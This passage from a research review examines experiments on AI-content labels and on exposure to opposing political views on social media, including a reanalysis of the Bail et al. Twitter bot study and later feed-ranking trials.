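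The wording of the label made little difference in Germany. The "Misleading" label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.28 standard deviations, and the "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.27. Readers may treat any label as a general signal to be careful. But the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the experiment compared a label stating the content's origin with one that also gave a mild warning. In an earlier American experiment that Pawelczyk and colleagues use as a benchmark, Wittenberg and colleagues found a reduction of 0.14 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.27 for the blunter "Manipulated".

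To study how labels affect brain activity, Mitrevska and colleagues recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 30 people viewing AI-generated and real faces with no label, a correct label or a wrong one. The signals they measured varied with the labels but not with whether the faces were real or generated. The researchers infer that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. Their data leave some doubt about this, because wrong labels produced a stronger response associated with re-evaluation, so viewers may have noticed that something did not fit. The researchers had also chosen AI faces that people reliably recognized as artificial, which would have made a mismatch easier to spot.

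### Rules that cannot label everything

Whether partial labelling does net harm depends on which false posts one counts. For AI images alone, the German estimates are fairly reassuring. If platforms label a third of AI fakes, as in the audit, perceived authenticity falls by about 9 points for the labelled third and rises by about 1 point for the rest, so the average falls by a little over 2 points. If the rise for unlabelled fakes were 3 points, the average would still fall by 1. At the estimated effect sizes, labels would do more good than harm once they covered about 11 per cent of AI fakes. This assumes that the rise for unlabelled fakes is no larger in a sparsely labelled feed than in one where half the fakes are labelled.

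The result looks worse once false claims with real photographs are included, because a rule that labels only AI-generated images will never label them. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, belief in such claims rose by about 4 points. If AI images accompanied 20 of every 100 false posts, a platform labeled all 20, and the effects stayed the same size, belief would fall by about 4 points for those 20 posts and rise by about 4 for the other 80, an average rise of over 2 points. That is probably too pessimistic, because labels would be rarer in such a feed than in the experiment. The estimate also comes from a single study. Still, better detection of AI images cannot remove the risk that people will believe unlabeled false claims more.

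It also matters who applies the labels. Most platforms leave disclosure largely to the person posting, and people who intend to deceive have good reason not to disclose. Honest users have a reason not to as well. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. If mainly honest people comply, labels will fall mostly on true posts, while deceptive images will go unlabeled and may gain credibility. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, labels lowered belief in true posts by about 8 points.

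One possible remedy is to label authentic material as well. YouTube already adds "Captured with a camera" to the descriptions of some videos when their metadata confirm it. This resembles the "TRUE" stamps that removed the implied truth effect in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment. However, those stamps marked the claim itself as true, while YouTube's notice shows only that the recording is authentic, so the Chernobyl photograph could carry such a notice and still mislead people who read its caption.

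More detailed disclosure might help people interpret a label. LeeYouk built a trial system in which creators explain where and why they used AI, and viewers can hide the generated parts of an image. In a test with 15 viewers, people who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the content more, which makes sense if the disclosure concerns only the image's origin. The test was too small to measure spillover. Platforms could also tell users that most AI images may go unlabelled and that the label does not indicate whether a claim is true. The Bayesian model suggests that users who know coverage is low would infer less from a missing label, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that researchers still need to test whether such explanations prevent the side effects. Even if they do, a false caption on a real photograph would still need a fact-checker's warning or a community note.

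## Experiments that paid people to follow or read the other side

Corrections and labels comment on particular posts, whereas exposure experiments add opposing views to what people read. The main evidence that such exposure backfires is still the 2018 Twitter bot experiment. Later experiments have mostly found no backfire, but they differ from the original in too many ways to simply overturn it.

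### A month with the opposing bot

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, preregistered three predictions. Exposure might reduce polarization, because contact between hostile groups can weaken stereotypes. It might increase polarization, because people argue against messages they dislike. Any backfire would be more likely among conservatives, whom earlier research had described as placing more value on certainty and tradition. The first two predictions contradict each other, so a shift in either direction would have matched one of them. The prediction about conservatives was more specific, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a chance finding in one subgroup.

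In mid-October 2017, a survey firm questioned 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. Respondents rated their agreement with ten statements about policy, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group of respondents $11 to follow a bot for a month, presenting the offer as unrelated to the first survey. They said the bot would retweet 24 messages a day but did not say what the messages would be about.

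Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one. The bots took their messages from a list of 4,176 political accounts belonging to elected officials, opinion leaders, media organizations and non-profit groups. Someone who read every message would have seen about 700 tweets over the month.

Because people can follow an account without reading it, the researchers paid participants up to $18 more to answer weekly surveys with questions about the tweets. The bots also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before each survey. About half of the followers could identify the animal. At the end of the month, everyone rated the ten policy statements again.

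Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not (p = 0.008). Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal (p = 0.45). These intent-to-treat estimates adjust for each person's first score and 12 other characteristics. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published test statistics, are about 0.03 to 0.21 for Republicans and −0.07 to 0.03 for Democrats, where positive values mean more conservative.

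The abstract describes the Republicans who followed the bot as "substantially more conservative". The effect of the offer was 0.11 standard deviations. On a ten-item scale, a change of 0.12 points is slightly more than what would result if every Republican moved one step to the right on only one statement.

The evidence that the parties reacted differently is also weaker than the evidence that Republicans reacted at all. Republicans moved 0.12 points towards their own side's extreme and Democrats moved 0.02, a gap of 0.10. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap runs from about zero to 0.20, so Democrats may be immune or may just have reacted less. The preprint that Bail and colleagues released in March 2018 overstated the evidence that Democrats reacted. Its abstract reported that they became slightly more liberal, without mentioning that the change was not statistically significant.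 The published version added this.

The analysis covers 697 Democrats and 542 Republicans, and is missing more than a quarter of the Republicans who took the first survey. Among the people who dropped out, only those who left after the random assignment could bias the comparison, in either direction.

### Why the effect seems to grow with exposure

Press coverage reported that Republicans became more conservative the more liberal tweets they took in. Such a dose effect would be strong evidence that the tweets themselves caused the change. Bail and colleagues also note that the effects increase with compliance. They estimate a complier effect of 0.19 points for Republicans who followed the bot throughout, 0.31 for those who correctly answered some of the questions about its tweets, and 0.60 for those who correctly answered all of them.

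These figures are complier effects, so the researchers calculated each one by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people counted as treated, not by comparing attentive readers with careless ones. For a given intent-to-treat effect, a smaller share produces a larger figure.

The published group sizes make it possible to repeat the division for Republicans:

| People counted as treated | Republicans, out of 316 offered the bot | 0.12 divided by their share | Published effect, Republicans (t) | Published effect, Democrats (t) |
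|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the bot | 316 | 0.12 | 0.12 (2.68) | −0.02 (−0.76) |
| Followed it throughout | 181 | 0.21 | 0.19 (2.73) | −0.04 (−0.75) |
| Answered some questions | 121 | 0.31 | 0.31 (2.73) | −0.05 (−0.75) |
| Answered all questions | 53 | 0.72 | 0.60 (2.53) | −0.14 (−0.75) |

Simple division gives results close to the published figures, which differ slightly because the published models also adjust for other characteristics. The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. It hardly changes from row to row because dividing by a smaller share raises the estimate and its standard error by about the same factor. For the 53 most attentive Republicans, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 1.06 points.

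The estimate for Democrats also grows with compliance, to seven times its original size, although there is no good evidence that the conservative bot affected them at all. If the arithmetic can produce that pattern from an effect that may well be zero, the same pattern among Republicans is not separate evidence that more exposure had a larger effect.

Nor can the last two Republican estimates both be right. The people who answered some questions and the people who answered all of them are separate groups. Dividing by the share of one group assumes that the bot had no effect on the other. If the bot had really moved 38 per cent of the Republicans by 0.31 points and another 17 per cent by 0.60, the average change would have been

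0.38 × 0.31 + 0.17 × 0.60 = 0.22

which is nearly twice the 0.12 that the experiment found.

Marshall (2016), in *Coarsening Bias*, explains the general problem with an example from education. A law that raises the school-leaving age keeps some pupils in school for an extra year, but they still don't finish high school. If that year affects how they later vote, a researcher who counts only graduates as treated will wrongly attribute its effect to graduation. In Marshall's data on British voters, this error made the effect of finishing high school on voting Conservative look three times as large as it was.

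For the bot, let P be the share of people who answered every question and B the bot's true effect on them. Let p be the share of other followers and b its effect on them. Counting only the first group as treated gives an estimate of

B + (p / P) × b

which is too large whenever the bot also moved the less attentive followers in the same direction. Suppose it moved every Republican follower by 0.21 points, however closely they read it, so that there was no dose effect at all. Of the 316 Republicans, 17 per cent answered every question and another 41 per cent followed the bot without doing so. The estimate for the first group would then be 0.21 + (0.41 ÷ 0.17) × 0.21, or about 0.72. That is larger than the published 0.60.

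The most believable complier effect is therefore the 0.19 for everyone who followed the bot throughout. The share of Republicans who followed to the end was almost exactly the share who accepted the offer, so few people can have been influenced by the bot and still counted as untreated. Marshall recommends measuring treatment in finer steps and estimating an average effect per step, which for the bot might be the effect per question answered correctly. This would remove the inflation, but an average would not show whether heavy exposure does more than light exposure. To find that out, researchers would have to assign the dose at random, for instance by giving some people six tweets a day and others 24.

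### Possible causes other than opposing views

Even if the bot made Republicans more conservative, opposing views may not have been the reason. The control group had no bot, so the treatment group saw more political content overall. Bail and colleagues could not rule out that this alone caused the change. Reading about politics every day might remind people which side they are on, even if the tweets come from their own party. A third group following a bot from its own side would have helped to settle this. If Republicans in that group had also become more conservative, opposing views would have been at most part of the cause.

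The liberal bot may also have shown Republicans more women and more people from racial and ethnic minorities, so the researchers could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to who was speaking. An experimenter could separate this from a reaction to the arguments by showing the same tweets under different names and photographs.

A third possibility is that the status of the people retweeted mattered. The bots mostly retweeted prominent people and organizations, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters. A Republican who dislikes political elites might resent a senator's tweet but listen to a neighbour with the same opinion. Bail and colleagues suggest that messages from non-elites, or offline contact, might work better.

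The researchers considered four other explanations and, after further analysis, thought them unlikely. People may have changed their answers because they knew researchers were watching them, or followers may only have learned which positions belonged to which party. One bot's messages may also have been more extreme than the other's, or the parties may have differed in how people of different ages use social media.

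Bail later conducted in-depth interviews about how people experienced the bots. In his 2021 book *Breaking the Social Media Prism*, he concludes that people tended to take the opposing messages as attacks on their own side rather than as arguments to consider, and that this strengthened their attachment to their side. Interviews can suggest why an effect occurs, but they are less useful for showing how common it is. This explanation also applies equally to Democrats and Republicans, so it doesn't account for a difference between the parties. If it is correct, people exposed to the other side should come to like it less, which the original experiment did not test with its policy scale.

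The article warns against assuming that opposing views increase polarization in every setting. It covers only people who identified with a party and used Twitter often, and who might have ignored the messages if they had not been paid. Bail (2018) was less careful that September in a newspaper article, *Twitter’s Flawed Solution to Political Polarization*, writing that "disrupting our Twitter echo chambers will most likely backfire". One experiment, with a clear result in one party, is not enough to support that forecast.

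### Arguments in a single sitting

Motivated reasoning predicts that opposing arguments will backfire too, and Levendusky found some support for this in 2013. He showed people clips from Fox News or MSNBC that went against their politics, and those who started with strong attitudes became more extreme.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for the same reaction in three survey experiments on contentious issues, two with participants from Mechanical Turk and one with a nationally representative sample. They found no sign of a backlash, even under conditions that theory suggested would favour one. In all three experiments, people's opinions moved in the direction of the information they were given. A later note, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, corrects eight errors in the published article, including three participant counts, none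 of which changes the conclusion.

These results make it unlikely that people usually respond to an unwelcome argument by becoming more opposed to it. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a month on Twitter, because someone might accept a reasonable point in a survey and still become irritated after hundreds of tweets from politicians they dislike. A stranger's tweet is also easier to dismiss than facts a researcher has asked you to read.

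### News subscriptions on Facebook

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) tested a much gentler and more realistic kind of exposure. In February and March 2018, he recruited 37,494 American adults through Facebook advertisements. He invited a random third to follow up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and the New York Times, and another third to follow up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal. The rest got no invitation. He did not pay participants to follow the outlets or require them to read the posts.

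Of the people invited to follow outlets from the other side, 48 per cent followed at least one, compared with 59 per cent of those invited to follow outlets from their own side. Levy counted anyone who followed at least one suggested outlet as having complied. This definition is broad but safe in this design, because someone who followed none of the outlets was unlikely to be affected by the invitation.

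The invitations changed what people read. Levy tracked the browsing of 1,835 participants who had installed an extension. Over the next two weeks, the liberal and conservative groups differed in the slant of the news sites they visited by 14 per cent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. The effect declined but was still detectable after twelve weeks.

About two months after the invitation, 17,635 people answered a second survey. It included 20 questions on political figures and issues then in the news, such as new tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Being offered conservative rather than liberal outlets moved opinions by 0.005 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The Republicans in the bot experiment had moved by more than twenty times as much. This average could have hidden a backfire among some participants,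 so Levy checked whether the effect depended on a person's ideology and found no evidence of a backfire.

Feelings towards the parties did change a little. Levy measured affective polarization with five questions, including how warmly people felt towards each party and whether they would be upset if their child married someone from the other one. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower than people offered outlets from their own side, and the effect for compliers was 0.06. The offer reduced the gap in warmth between the two parties by 0.58 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 0.96 degrees for compliers. For comparison, that gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees among Americans from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included.

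This comparison has an advantage over the bot experiment because both groups were offered more news, so an increase in political content of any kind cannot easily explain the difference between them. But it doesn't show whether opposing outlets reduced hostility or friendly ones increased it. Levy's comparisons with the control group suggest that the opposing outlets accounted for most of the difference. However, 49 per cent of the control group took the second survey, compared with 46 per cent of each invited group. When he allowed for the largest bias this uneven drop-out could have caused, he could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

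Levy suggests that people felt warmer towards the other party without agreeing with it more because they learned its reasons but did not give them much weight. He found little sign that they had learned new facts or come to see that party as less extreme. The largest change was that they found it less difficult to see things from its point of view. For example, a supporter of tariffs who reads that opponents are worried about prices may still care more about jobs, and so keep her opinion, but no longer think that her opponents are foolish or malicious. This explanation fits the results, although Levy did not test it directly.

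The effect was somewhat stronger among people who started out less hostile to the other party. Repulsion models would predict this if hostile people are harder to attract. But the difference was only weakly significant, and even if it is real, a smaller benefit among hostile people is not a backfire.

### Homepages and hostile websites

Guess and colleagues used a stronger intervention than Levy. They asked people to make Fox News or HuffPost their browser's homepage for a month, follow the outlet on Facebook and subscribe to its newsletters. They found no polarizing effect, with 361 people in the Fox News group, 360 in the HuffPost group and 377 in the control group. The study tested partisan news in general, because the outlet could match or oppose a participant's politics.

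Casas and colleagues tried to create conditions in which a backfire should be easy to find. They gave liberals an incentive to read articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, three strongly conservative sites, and conservatives an incentive to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation, which are about as far to the left. Of the 958 people who agreed to participate, 639 were in the treatment group. Every other day for twelve days, they chose a political article on one of the sites, pasted its address into a short survey and wrote a reaction to the article. About two-thirds completed each of the six tasks properly. According to browsing records, they spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on an article, far longer than on a typical news page.

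Afterwards, participants answered 15 questions about the economy, climate change, guns, immigration and Donald Trump's presidency. Their views had not become more extreme on any of the five issues compared with the control group's. Those who did at least five of the six tasks became more moderate on gun control. People with a strong party identity, who should be the most likely to argue back, reacted no differently from anyone else.

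Participants did not become more hostile towards the other party or towards people of the opposing ideology. They did become slightly more negative about people who disagreed with them on some issues, such as immigration. But these differences were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the large number of such outcomes they had tested.

The written reactions help explain why so little changed. For every site except The American Spectator, more than half of the reactions were neutral or positive, and fewer than one in ten contained uncivil language. On average, readers rated even these outlets as fairly moderate. One Democrat gained some respect for Trump from an article by a conservative writer, and one Republican agreed with a proposed tax credit for housing costs. But readers could choose their articles and may have avoided the ones most likely to anger them.

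This experiment is strong evidence against a large backfire, but weaker evidence against one as small as Bail and colleagues found. The final survey covered 505 people in the treatment group and 279 in the control group. Without adjustment for earlier answers, the margin of error would be about 0.15 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of 0.11 in the bot experiment. Casas and colleagues did adjust for earlier answers, which makes their estimates more precise. But only 247 of those assigned to read opposing sites were conservatives, the group in which a backfire had appeared before.

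More people also dropped out of the treatment group, where about 21 per cent did not complete the final survey, compared with 13 per cent of the control group. The researchers found no worrying differences between those who stayed in the two groups. That is reassuring about traits such as age and party, but the articles may still have driven away the people they annoyed most.

### Which differences might explain the results

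The experiments varied in several respects at once:

| Experiment | Source of the opposing views | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Politicians, opinion leaders and organizations on Twitter | 24 tweets a day for a month, paid | Republicans slightly more conservative, no clear change in Democrats |
| Guess and Coppock | Information shown in a survey | One sitting | Opinions moved towards the information |
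| Levy | News outlets on Facebook | Up to four subscriptions for about two months, unpaid | No detectable change in opinions, slightly less hostility |
| Guess and colleagues | Fox News or HuffPost | Homepage, Facebook page and newsletters for a month | No polarization found |
| Casas and colleagues | Strongly partisan websites | Six articles in twelve days, with an incentive | No clear change in opinions or hostility |

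Differences in what the studies measured don't fully explain their conflicting results. Levy's best-known result is about feelings and Bail and colleagues' is about policy, so both could be right, since a person can become more conservative and also dislike Democrats a little less. But Levy also measured opinions and found no backfire, and Casas and colleagues found none on either outcome. The results on feelings count against the idea that people generally experience opposing views as an attack, because hostility should then have risen in both Levy's experiment and Casas and colleagues'.

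Payment is a more promising explanation. Levy points out that conservatives who can't stand MSNBC would probably decline a free subscription, but might follow a similar source for money. A backfire confined to such people would appear in the bot experiment but not in Levy's. Bail and colleagues also asked participants to turn off Twitter's ranking algorithm, which made the tweets harder to miss, whereas Facebook's algorithm showed people relatively few posts from the opposing outlets they had followed. Yet Casas and colleagues also used incentives, with sources that most participants would never have chosen, and found no backfire, so payment alone does not seem to be enough to cause one.

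It might matter in combination with a larger dose. Reading all six articles took about 16 minutes. If a tweet takes five seconds to read, a month of the bot's daily retweets would take an hour. Casas and colleagues describe their treatment as strong compared with a single exposure, but weaker than the bot. None of these experiments assigned different doses at random, so this explanation is untested.

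The messenger could matter too. A news article usually gives some facts and perhaps quotes both sides, whereas a politician's tweet may be little more than an attack on the reader's party. Levy thinks it plausible that opposing opinion leaders upset people more than opposing news outlets do. The experiments cannot separate the messenger's effect from the platform's, because the only one with politicians' messages was also the only one on Twitter. In the 2025 experiment on AI-written policy messages, the text was about equally persuasive whether the label credited an expert AI model or a human expert. That suggests the argument can matter more than its source, but neither label named a politician from the other party. Researchers could have an AI system argue the other side's case in conversation, keeping the argument constant while changing the name attached to it.

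Chance may also have played a part, though it is more likely to have exaggerated the bot's effect on Republicans than to have created it. If the bot had no effect on them, a difference this large would arise in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. But a small experiment can detect a small effect only when luck makes it look bigger, so effects that first appear in small experiments tend to shrink when other researchers repeat them.

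No exact replication of the bot experiment appears to have been published. A replication with the same number of participants would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. An 80 per cent chance would require roughly 2,400 Republicans instead of 542. Even a successful replication could not show that opposing views caused the shift unless it included a third group following a bot from its own side, which would add to the cost.

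## Experiments that changed what the feed shows

Few people would follow a bot that retweets politicians they dislike unless they were paid. A platform can expose people to other views less intrusively by changing what appears in a feed they already use. In most of the experiments below, the platform or a browser extension moved posts up or down, hid some or added others while participants scrolled as usual. Some participants were paid to take part, but not to read particular posts. The change in exposure is smaller than in experiments that paid people to see opposing views, but closer to what a real policy change would produce.

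### Fewer posts from the user's own side

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 23,377 American adults during the 2020 presidential election. The researchers ran it with Meta, which could not block the results.

From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook demoted all content from friends, Pages and groups on the user's own political side in the treatment group's feeds, including posts unrelated to politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Sources from the other side supplied 27.9 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent in the control group. Sources that leaned neither way made up the rest of the difference.

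The treatment group saw about 71 posts a day from the other side, and the control group about 55. Few of these were political, since politics makes up about 7 per cent of what a typical American sees on Facebook. At that rate, the change added roughly one political post a day from the other side, while the Twitter bot added 24.

After the election, the researchers compared the groups on eight preregistered attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and opinions on issues. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the data rule out effects larger than about 0.1 in either direction. The eighth outcome, how closely people's votes and candidate ratings matched their ideology, rose by 0.056, in the direction of a backfire, but this estimate was less precise and not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes.

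The treatment also reduced uncivil posts, from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of views. If less incivility made people friendlier while more opposing content made them more hostile, the two effects could have cancelled out. Cancelling out on so many outcomes would be quite a coincidence, and none of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after adjustment either.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons, and they warn that the two may not have equal and opposite effects. The reduction also made participants more likely to like, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to engage with each post from the other side.

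### Less hostile politics on X

Sorting posts by their source's political side ignores how hostile the posts are. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. About one in ten posts in participants' feeds did.

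The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X with a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days, to measure a baseline, and altered the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 people, it added about eleven hostile posts a day that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

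Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the two opposite treatments moved feelings in opposite directions, which is more convincing than either result alone. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

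The treatments also changed how angry people felt while scrolling, by about 5 points out of 100, but this difference had disappeared by the post-experiment survey. That survey took place only a day after the treatment ended, so it could not measure whether the change in warmth lasted.

Demoting hostile posts therefore had its intended effect, at least for a week. The other experiment may help explain the bot result. The added posts came from the participant's own side and still increased hostility towards the other party, so the tone of political content may matter more than which side it comes from. However, Piccardi and colleagues did not add hostile posts from the other party, which would have been more like politicians' tweets attacking the reader's side.

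### Five ranking methods on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the organizers chose the other two. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension applied one randomly chosen method to each participant's feeds, or left the platforms' own ranking in place for a control group of 2,729. The final sample of 9,386 people had kept the extension for at least a week.

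Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five methods (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.051). The measure combines warmth towards each party with how comfortable people are having friends from each. The gap in warmth alone shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown in two and a half years in the United States, but this change was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Participants seemed to warm towards the other party about as much as they cooled towards their own.

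The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers in the third column mean less polarization.

| Method | Change to the feed | Affective polarization, standard deviations | User experience, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments with qualities such as curiosity and compassion up | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 |
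| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved insults and outrage down | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 |

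All five estimates point towards less polarization, but they are weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because Stray and colleagues compared every method with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five methods would look more effective than they were.

The last three methods in the table showed people new posts, as the bot did. Diverse Approval replaced each political post with one that a language model predicted both an average Democrat and an average Republican would find valuable. The new posts came from sources such as news outlets without a strong slant, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress. The estimated effect on polarization was close to zero.

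Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that might show a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans, or a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. In other posts, a source the user usually agreed with took a position the user didn't share. Filters kept out strongly partisan posts and many written to provoke outrage. The estimated fall in polarization was small and could be due to chance.

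This method was meant to correct exaggerated beliefs about the other party, but on one measure participants came to think that party was more supportive of political violence, by 0.072 standard deviations. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the study tested 40 combinations of method and survey outcome, so about four results that strong would be expected by chance.

Add News inserted posts from 95 outlets, giving a quarter of the weight to left-leaning sources, a quarter to right-leaning ones and half to moderate ones. The added posts made up at most 15 per cent of what a user saw in a day. Polarization fell by 0.044 standard deviations, slightly more than in Levy's experiment with news subscriptions. Participants did no better on a quiz about recent headlines, so learning more news probably doesn't explain the fall.

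The bot had shifted the views of Republicans in particular. In this experiment, with all five methods combined, polarization fell by 0.032 standard deviations among non-Democrats and by 0.026 among Democrats. Non-Democrats also scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the news quiz, while Democrats' scores did not fall. The lower scores could be a harmful side effect, but this is one of many subgroup results and needs a second test.

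Participants spent very little time on the new posts. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where they spent an average of eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined. A fifth of that time is less than two minutes. The three methods that added posts started in October, so participants had used them for only about three months by the final survey in January.

The abstract reports an increase in negative experiences on social media, but the study measured good and bad experiences together in one index. Two questions asked about good experiences (meaningful connections and learning something useful) and two about bad ones, such as seeing content that was bad for the world. The index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, even as people became slightly less hostile. The fall could mean more bad experiences, fewer good ones or both. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes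 accounted for most of it. Stray and colleagues suggest this happened because these methods replaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. That fits Challenging Stereotypes, but Add News removed nothing, so unwelcome news or surprising opinions may explain the fall better.

### Hidden insults on Nextdoor

These trials measured attitudes, whereas Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, studied what people did when a platform hid offensive posts. They report two trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network where people join under their real names and talk to others in nearby neighbourhoods. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers controlled the analysis.

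In 2022, the platform hid offensive comments only after a member had reported them. By then many people had read them, and views of offensive comments fell by 12 per cent. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared and hid the offensive ones from the newsfeed, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent.

Neither filter detectably changed how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted. Users did not write more offensive content, as they might if hiding insults provoked resentment, and they did not write less of it either. Grüning and Katsaros think this is because the filters worked silently, so users who didn't know that a comment was hidden could neither resent the filtering nor learn from it.

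Another reason may be that there were so few offensive posts to hide. They made up only about one in 1,700 post views in the second trial's control group, so removing 95 per cent of those views leaves a feed that looks much the same.

The trials are also less precise about offensive writing than their size suggests. They could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, which is a tiny change for something common, such as visiting the site. But very few people write offensive comments, so the standard deviation is many times the average. By a rough calculation from the published averages, offensive commenting would have to rise by almost half for the second trial to reliably detect it.

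### Comments that disagree with the post

Readers also see opposing views in the comments under a post, which whoever runs the page can hide. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) used the ability to hide comments in an experiment on about a million American Facebook users in spring 2025. The users saw an advertisement about environmental justice, made with the racial justice organization Color of Change. It appeared with two supportive comments, two opposing comments, one of each or none. All the comments came from real users.

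Supportive comments had little effect on what people did next, except that more people clicked to expand the post. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by 43 per cent compared with no comments, and clicks on the link by 15 per cent. The 43 per cent increase was small in absolute terms, from about 20 to 29 interactions for every 100,000 people, or roughly 25 more in a group of 265,000.

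Opposing comments had the clearest effects in conservative areas, where they raised interactions by 15 per 100,000 people. The estimates for progressive areas were small and imprecise. Donati and Song classified areas by how residents voted in 2020, so they cannot tell whether conservatives themselves were responding. Most of the extra interactions supported the original post. Perhaps seeing an objection prompted people who agreed with the post to defend it.

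More engagement did not mean more support for the cause. In a separate survey experiment with 3,868 people, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organization by 7.2 per cent. The comments usually went against Democrats' views and made them angrier and more annoyed than Republicans, but the effects on attitudes and donations did not differ significantly between the parties. This is some evidence that people can resent an opposing view and still move towards it. If so, researchers who measure only anger or angry replies could mistake persuasion for a backfire.

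### How large a backfire could remain

The ranking experiment sets the tightest limits on any increase in affective polarization. Judging by the 95 per cent confidence intervals, Diverse Approval could have increased it by at most 0.024 standard deviations and Challenging Stereotypes by at most 0.017. An increase of 0.024 would widen the warmth gap by about 1.3 degrees if the two measures move together as they did in the pooled results. The intervals for Add News and for demoting hostile posts on X exclude any increase.

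The limits are looser for policy opinions, where the bot experiment found its effect. Only the Facebook election trial measured these, and its results rule out a backfire of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. The bot moved Republicans by 0.11, so a similar effect across all users would probably have been visible. However, none of these feeds delivered a steady stream of messages from the other side's politicians, so the limits apply to mild changes in a feed and are weak evidence about exposure as heavy as the bot's.

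### When everyone's feed changes

All these trials randomized individuals (or, in the comments experiment, treated them as separate) while the rest of the platform did not change. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the results may therefore be a poor guide to polarization, which develops through interactions between people. They object to claims that the Facebook election trials "rule out" moderate or large effects of the platform on society.

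Part of their argument is that a few months with fewer like-minded posts cannot reveal what years of such posts have done. Similarly, if long-time users of a language app stopped using it for a week, they would forget very little, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. This is a strong objection to using the trials to clear Facebook of past harm. It matters less for predicting whether a new measure would backfire, because the measure, like the trials, would have to start with a platform's existing users.

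Feedback is a more serious problem for that question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short trials to a two-week study of people who give up smoking, which would find irritability and weight gain but miss the health benefits. On a platform, people who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which changes what their friends see. Politicians and news outlets may also write differently once a new ranking rewards different posts. A trial with a few thousand users scattered across the country is too small to cause either change.

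A simulation suggests what such trials could miss. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled what users see and what they then retweet as separate steps, and fitted the model to political discussion on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. When they gave all simulated users a chronological feed, the audience became less segregated, in that groups of politicians and news outlets shared more of their followers. In real trials on Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on individuals' polarization.

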